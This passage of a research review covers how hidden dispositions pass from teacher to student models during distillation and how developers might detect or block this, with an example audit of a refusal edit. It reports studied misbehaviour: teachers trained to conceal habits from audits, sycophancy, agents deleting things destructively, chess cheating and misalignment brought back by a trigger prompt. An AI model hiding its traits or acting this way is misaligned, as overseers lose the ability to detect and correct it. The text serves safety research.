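Narrow training may also make these traces unusually clear. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations instead of weights, using the first few tokens of random web text. For a student that had picked up a preference for cats from number lists, the difference between its activations and its base model's pointed to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". But in the paper's wider tests, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed such traces. A safety edit with varied prompts could leave fainter traces than training on 100,000 number lists.

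Another approach, used in *WaXup* (2026), is to train a separate model to describe weight changes in sentences. Sentences could express more than a word list, but the model has to be trained first.

### Recovering the teacher's instruction from its text

A developer can also search before training any student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* asks which system prompt would make the original model most likely to write the dataset. If the teacher was the original model with instruction s*, the expected loss under another instruction s is

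L(s) = H(s*) + average KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s)),

where H(s*) is the teacher's own randomness and the average runs over the requests x. The KL term is zero when s = s*, so no other instruction can fit better. With unlimited data and a perfect search, the developer would recover the instruction.

Searching all possible sentences is impractical, so the paper's method, SALVE, works in two stages. It first uses gradient descent to find 128 vectors that make the data as likely as possible when used in place of a system prompt. To turn these vectors into words, it then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt. Because the model's answers are unreliable, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, trying 64 continuations per round and keeping the four that best predict a sample of the data.

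SALVE was tested on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and it named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also has the model describe learned vectors in words named it in 7 runs, and seven methods without that step never did. One prompt that SALVE recovered described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Each run took about 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU.

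The researchers then made the task harder in three ways:

- They diluted the lists with unrelated numbers. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to acquire the preference.
- They replaced the teacher's instruction with a steering vector. SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, it considered a prompt with the right animal but chose one that fitted the numbers better.
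- They selected 25,000 comparisons between answers from a public collection, choosing those that best matched an instruction to be sycophantic or malicious. Training on them made five different models more sycophantic or more misaligned. For nearly every model, at least one of three SALVE runs recovered a prompt from which another language model could often guess the change.

The last result is the most relevant to safety edits because sycophancy is a realistic disposition. Runs on randomly chosen comparisons almost always produced generic prompts, so SALVE was not finding sycophancy everywhere. But some prompts also included invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates, and a developer who did not know the answer might take these seriously.

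The three methods need different kinds of access.

| Method | Weights | Training data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIFLE | Original model and several students | Several datasets by one teacher | One fine-tune per dataset |
| Weight lens | Original model and one student | None | Very little, plus neutral students for comparison |
| SALVE | Original model | The dataset under suspicion | About 1.5 GPU-hours per run |

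Their success rates come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked. Most were also measured on preferences that a single noun can name. Madl found a harder case, in which students acquired a teacher's habit of agreeing with users' false claims even though the loss excluded words of agreement and correction. The effect reached about 63% of the teacher's, and four audits failed to detect it in two model families. Madl did not test STIFLE, the weight lens or SALVE, so it is unknown whether any of them would have detected it.

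### Dispositions already in the starting weights

STIFLE and the weight lens both begin by subtracting the starting weights, so neither can find a disposition that was already there and that the edit didn't change. This conclusion follows directly from the formulas, not from an experiment. The limitation matters particularly for self-distilled edits, because their gradient is zero wherever teacher and student agree.

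SALVE should also miss a disposition that the original model already has, but for a different reason. It searches for an instruction that explains how the data differ from what the original model would write. If that model already flatters, flattering replies need no such explanation. On data from a refusal edit, the best-fitting instruction would be the safety instruction that the developer wrote.

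A developer could instead subtract the weights of an older version of the model, from before it acquired the habit. The difference would include the habit and everything else the model had learned since. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compared released chat models with their base versions in this way, and found traces of training on subjects such as mathematics and emoji. When they analysed the finished weights alone, the results varied greatly from one model to another.

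*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) avoids the subtraction. It fine-tunes a small number of the model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and infers from how the model learns whether the behaviour was already there. In principle, this could reveal a retained disposition, even one that appears only in unknown circumstances. But the auditor must already suspect the behaviour to supply examples of it. The method is still a proof of concept, with no measured rate of misses or false alarms.

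## Which tests and training controls would have caught each case

Developers who make a safety edit will mostly rely on simpler checks than searching for unknown dispositions, such as filtering the training data, testing the teacher and the student, and recording where the data came from. They can also change the training to make hidden transfer less likely.

### Filtering the data and testing the teacher

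Filtering the training data worked poorly in almost every experiment. Prasanna and colleagues had a language model flag training answers that showed the teacher's hidden habit. It flagged between 0.01% and over 80% of the answers, depending on the habit. Removing the flagged answers did not significantly change how readily the students admitted the habit.

Leaving a word out of the loss does not reliably stop the student from learning to favour it. Madl excluded the name of a brand the teacher favoured, but the student's average probability for that name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its original value. The teacher had also raised the probability of words the model represents similarly, and the student learned the preference through them.

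The number of texts a filter rejects can still be evidence about the teacher. In the deletion experiment by Dang and colleagues, the filter discarded at most 3 of 400 plans by either control teacher, far fewer than for the deletion-prone teachers. But a low count is weak evidence that a teacher lacks the preference, since the preference also passed from larger Qwen teachers whose plans mostly survived the filter.

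Testing the teacher directly would have exposed most of the planted dispositions if the developer had asked the right questions. This test is especially easy when the teacher is the original model with an instruction, because the developer only has to ask the same questions with and without the instruction.

This test fails if the teacher conceals its habit. Prasanna and colleagues trained teachers to do this. Under the most direct of three system prompts, the teachers still revealed their habits in 22% of answers, and their students did so in 65%, counting each student's most revealing checkpoint (a copy saved during training). Another language model, given three answers but not told the habit, identified at least its topic in 78% of trials for students and 38% for teachers. A different method of training teachers to conceal their habits cut the rates at which models revealed them to 0.3%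 for teachers and 7% for students.

### Comparing the student with other models

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained control students on text from teachers with no preference. The controls' probabilities for particular animals still moved up and down during training, most of all for animals the original model already favoured. Some preferences in the other students rose sharply and then fell, so a test of the final checkpoint would have missed them. A developer should at least test the checkpoint users will get.

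Madl's sycophancy experiment shows how a control can also prevent a false alarm. A model that has simply become more agreeable will agree more with true claims as well as false ones, so Madl measured

transfer = change in agreement with false claims − change in agreement with true claims.

Madl also trained students of a contrarian teacher, which disagreed with users whether or not the users were right. A separate model judged the students' written replies, and control students that had only learned to give neutral answers appeared 86% to 103% as contrarian as the teacher. Without these controls, the judge's scores would have looked like clear evidence of transfer.

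The number of options in a test matters too. Dang and colleagues varied how many harmless alternatives to deletion the agent had:

| Harmless alternatives | Original model | Student of deletion-prone teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 82.7% |
| 2 | 40.6% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 37.1% |

With one alternative, the original model was already so destructive that the inherited preference barely showed. The usual ability tests did not reveal it either, because the student's scores changed little.

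None of these comparisons reliably detects a capability that training has suppressed. Lee and colleagues' two students had nearly the same outputs, and only a relearning attack showed which one had retained its Korean ability. A retained disposition is easier to detect because it still shows in behaviour, but the developer has to check how often the student shows it, not just how much it changed.

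### The trait-transfer matrix

A developer who knows which trait to look for can still test for the wrong one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* used 30 possible traits in each of several categories, such as colours, cities and animals. Each teacher preferred one of them, and the researchers measured how its student's probability changed for all 30. They arranged the results in a trait-transfer matrix:

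SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of ln [p(z′ | q, student of z) / p(z′ | q, original model)].

Each row is a teacher's trait z and each column is a possible answer z′. Most experiments measure only the diagonal, which shows how much students gained their teacher's trait. The other entries show what else changed in the students.

In one example, the teacher preferred vermilion. The student's log-probability for "vermilion" rose by only 0.16 nats, while its log-probabilities for "scarlet" and "red" rose by 6.21 and 10.89. A test that asked only about vermilion would have found almost no change.

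In 678 (75%) of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental setting, another trait gained more log-probability than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, at least one trait that gained more came from the same group as the teacher's, such as the same family of colours. This measure can exaggerate the pattern, because an answer that is already likely has little room to rise. The original model gave "blue" 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colours, so "blue" could gain at most ln(1/0.885) ≈ 0.12 nats. But the pattern remained when the researchers ranked answers by their final probabilities.

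To look for clusters, the researchers subtracted each row's and column's average and added back the overall average. This removes the effect of teachers that raise every answer and of answers that rise under every teacher. After this adjustment, transfer between different traits was stronger within groups than between them in all 30 settings.

The clusters suggest that developers should also test dispositions related to the expected one. A refusal edit might affect curtness, warnings or willingness to disagree. These are guesses, because the study covered only simple preferences and nobody has published a matrix for dispositions like these.

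The study's most useful shortcut doesn't require training a student. The researchers took the average change that the teacher's instruction caused in the model's activations, added 0.3 times this vector to the original model and asked it the test questions. Across twelve settings, the resulting changes correlated with the matrix at 0.35 to 0.81. A developer could do the same with a refusal instruction to choose which of a hundred dispositions to test first. The study used teachers and students with the same starting weights, as in self-distillation.

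Short trial runs are a poor substitute for full ones because, early in training, colour preferences changed in much the same way whatever the teacher's favourite colour was. Effects specific to each teacher emerged later.

### Records of where the data came from

Training records can help even when every test misses the problem. If a developer discovers that a teacher cheats, a record of which models learned from it shows which students to re-examine. Madl argues for keeping such records, as do Dang and colleagues. For a self-distilled edit, a useful record would include the exact starting weights, the teacher's instruction, the filter's rejection rate and whether the student received soft labels.

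If there is no record of the teacher, a developer can try to infer it from the student's answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested a method for this on two groups of 19 small students. The method scored 0.970 and 1.000 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. It seems less useful for self-distillation, because the possible teachers are all versions of one model and probably write alike.

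None of these studies describes how AI companies check model-generated data before training their own products on it. Madl examined one released model, OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, by looking for words that had become unusually likely compared with its base model. These words included "always", "usually" and "avoid", which are typical of a cautious assistant. Madl's tool for such scans can use clean control students to set its alarm threshold. The tool looks for favoured words, so a scan that finds none is not evidence that the model has no hidden triggers.

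### Training controls for unknown traits

KL regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, as in the liminal training that Kitkana and Arora tried on digit classifiers. With O for the original model's probabilities and S for the student's, the loss for sampled text becomes

Loss = −Σᵢ log S(xᵢ | cᵢ) + λ Σᵢ KL(O(· | cᵢ) ‖ S(· | cᵢ)).

Yanagisawa and colleagues applied liminal training to language models, keeping λ at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then lowering it steadily to zero. Averaged over five language models, ordinary training on number lists raised the probability of the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points, while liminal training raised it by 0.2. With worked mathematics solutions, ordinary training raised it by 3.32 points and liminal training by 0.85.

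The penalty slightly reduced students' average improvement on the mathematics test, from 23.0 points to 22.2. But Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its improvement, and Gemma-3-4B still gained 4.14 points of animal preference. The penalty also requires an extra pass through the original model for each update. Applying it only at the end of training worked less well, and stopping training early did not prevent transfer.

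These results seem to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that regularisation increases transfer. However, they penalised changes to the weights, while liminal training penalises changes to the predictions. A weight change small enough to satisfy their penalty can still affect a student's favourite animal. Even so, the digit classifier largely caught up once liminal training's penalty faded, so the protection may depend on stopping at the right time.

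The evidence for more serious traits is less encouraging. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably produce hidden misalignment in their models, so they could not test the method on it. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026; not the EOPSA group) tried a KL penalty on students trained on number lists written by a malicious teacher. After ordinary training, 29.55% of the students' answers were misaligned. A weak penalty lowered this to 26.29%. A strong one lowered it to 3.57% but also reduced accuracy on the number task by 12.3 points.

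In a refusal edit, the developer would have to apply a KL penalty to harmless prompts only, because on harmful prompts it would penalize the refusals the edit is meant to teach. On harmless prompts, the penalty would help keep out new habits, but it would also preserve the original model's bad ones.

Prasanna and colleagues compared several other controls. Their student model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, learned from a Qwen model that had a favourite animal and was better at mathematics. The training set mixed answers to everyday questions with solutions to competition problems, and a filter removed references to the animal.

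| Training data | Names the teacher's animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, used 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Student paraphrased the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Student paraphrased the answers in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Student paraphrased whole answers | 5% | 53% |

Repeating a small set worked best, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that more distinct lists pass on more of a preference. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that students memorise the wording instead of picking up the hidden signal, but they do not know whether this would protect against complex traits. Replacing some of the teacher's text with the student's own reduced both the preference and the gain in mathematics.

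### Training controls for known traits

Liu and colleagues' own method, corridor regularisation, restricts movement in one direction only. It works as follows:

1. Write questions with some answers that show the trait and others that do not.
2. Measure how likely the original model finds these answers under system prompts with and without the trait. The difference gives a trait direction.
3. Every few updates, measure how far the student has moved along this direction since training began. Call this distance c.
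4. Penalise the student only if c leaves a narrow corridor from −h to h:

   Loss = ordinary loss + λ [max(0, c − h)² + max(0, −h − c)²].

With the malicious teacher, corridor regularisation cut misaligned answers in Qwen2.5-7B from 29.55% to 6.45% with no measurable loss of accuracy on the number task. In a student that was learning both malice and a love of owls, it cut misaligned answers from 43.1% to 0.0% and mentions of owls from 21.3% to 1.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, training against animal preferences lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points.

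It is less clear that the exact trait direction matters. In one test, owls appeared in 15.4% of answers after ordinary training and 2.0% after training with the corridor. The rate was 2.6% when Liu and colleagues used a direction built after shuffling the animal labels, but 13.0% when they used a random direction perpendicular to the owl direction. Perhaps it is enough to keep the student's answers about animals from changing, but someone would still have to know that animals are the subject to protect.

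The corridor is centred on the original model, so it can't remove a disposition retained from that model. If training happened to make a flattering model much less flattering, the second penalty term would push it back toward its original level of flattery.

Masking divergence tokens mostly prevented transfer through Schrodi and colleagues' number lists, but it worked less well for Tang and Yen's science answers. Liu and colleagues found that in number lists of roughly 40 tokens, the five most informative tokens held about 71% of the evidence for the teacher's malicious instruction and 67% of the evidence for its owl instruction. To find the tokens to mask, the developer needs extra teachers with other versions of the trait. In a refusal edit, the positions where the instructed teacher differs from the original model include the ones that train the student to refuse, so masking them all would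 cancel the edit.

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to the student's training prompts, then removes it when deploying the model. This can work because the derivative S(v) − T(v) is small when the student's probabilities are already close to the teacher's. If the training prompts include "You love owls", the student's probabilities already resemble those of the owl-loving teacher, so there is little about owls left to learn.

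Two papers with the same main title introduced the method. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, includes a test with training answers that were both playful and brief. A model asked for brevity during training became almost as playful as one trained normally, but hardly briefer than before training. With some other combinations of traits, the instruction pushed the requested trait below its original level.

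The instruction has to name the trait fairly exactly. Prasanna and colleagues tried instructions ranging from one that described a general love of animals to one that named the teacher's particular animal. More specific instructions gave more protection, and none noticeably reduced the gain in mathematics. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds that instructions meant to bring out bad advice often fail to do so, perhaps because safety-trained models reject them. It also reports that weaker instructions tend to protect less.

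Self-distillation adds a difficulty because the developer has to discover the unwanted side effect before writing the student's prompt, which should contain only that side effect, for example "answer curtly". If the prompt included the teacher's whole safety instruction, the two models would agree everywhere and the student would not learn anything, including how to refuse.

Inoculation can also turn a general disposition into a conditional one. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, models trained on insecure code behaved well by default if their training prompts had called them malicious. The system prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back. Prompts about writing code also did so to some degree, even one that asked for secure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts are better at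 bringing back the trained behavior the more closely they reproduce the model's internal state during training. Similar wording predicted this less well, so a developer can't find every dangerous prompt by looking for paraphrases of the training prompt.

### The cases side by side

In the table below, "missed" under "text filter" means the disposition transferred even though the text had passed a filter, the text contained no example of the disposition, or the loss excluded the telltale words. A dash means the researchers did not try the check.

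| Experiment | Text filter | Test of the teacher | Student against original | Student against control | Search for an unknown trait | Relearning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite animals, number lists | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | – |
| Suppressed Korean and arithmetic (Lee and colleagues) | – | Missed | Missed | Missed | – | Caught |
| Bad advice (Askin and colleagues) | Missed | Caught | Caught | – | – | – |
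| Accepting harm (Tang and Yen) | Missed | Caught | Missed in two of three students | Caught | – | – |
| Triggered refusals (Mansurov and colleagues) | Missed | Caught with the trigger | Caught with the trigger | – | – | – |
| Sycophancy (Madl) | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | – |
| Concealed habits (Prasanna and colleagues) | Missed | Mostly missed | Caught for two habits | Caught | – | – |
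| Deletion by agents (Dang and colleagues) | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | – | – |
| Cheating at chess (*Beyond Owls*) | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | – | – |
| Repeated self-distillation (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | – | Missed in the first teacher | Caught | Caught | – | – |
| Unrelated side effects of OPSA's refusal edit | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The table makes the behavioural tests look better than they are, because the researchers mostly knew what to ask. The dashes in the last row also matter, because that case is the closest to ordinary practice.

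### A sample audit of a refusal edit

Suppose a developer uses OPSA to teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. The audit needs five models:

- the original chatbot
- the teacher, which is the original with the safety instruction
- the edited student
- a control student
- an older version of the chatbot, in case the original already has a bad habit

A teacher with no instruction would leave the control student almost unchanged. A better control teacher has an instruction on a harmless subject, such as page layout, that changes its answers about as much as the safety instruction does, measured by KL divergence.

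The developer could then proceed in this order:

1. List dispositions to test, including familiar faults such as flattery and cheating, and likely neighbours of refusal such as curtness and missing warnings. Use the activation shortcut to decide which to test first.
2. Ask the original and the teacher the same questions. If the instruction has an unwanted side effect, rewrite it before training.
3. Train the student and the control with at least three random seeds each, since Dang and colleagues' results varied widely between seeds. Save checkpoints and record the settings.
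4. Test all five models under several system prompts, including the default one and the safety instruction. If the chatbot can use tools, include tasks that it can carry out, with several harmless options.
5. Search the students' weight changes for traits that are not on the list.

A relearning attack is optional here. Refusal training isn't meant to erase knowledge, so the attack would mainly show how easily someone could undo the refusals.

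The sample has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

independent answers from each model. With 30 dispositions on the list, one or two would look significant by chance, so the developer should repeat any positive result with new questions.

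These invented results show how to read the comparison:

| Share of answers | Older version | Original | Teacher | Control student | Edited student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 12% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Omits a warning about a dangerous drug combination | 9% | 10% | 38% | 12% | 27% |
| Adds needless emoji | 25% | 25% | 24% | 9% | 8% |

The chatbot acquired its flattery after the older version, and the student retained it. The control student rarely omits warnings, so the edit added that tendency. Both students stopped using emoji, so training in general probably caused that change rather than the safety instruction.

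The missing warnings would have been the easiest of the three to prevent. The teacher's answers already lacked warnings in step 2, when rewriting a sentence of the instruction might have been enough to fix the problem.
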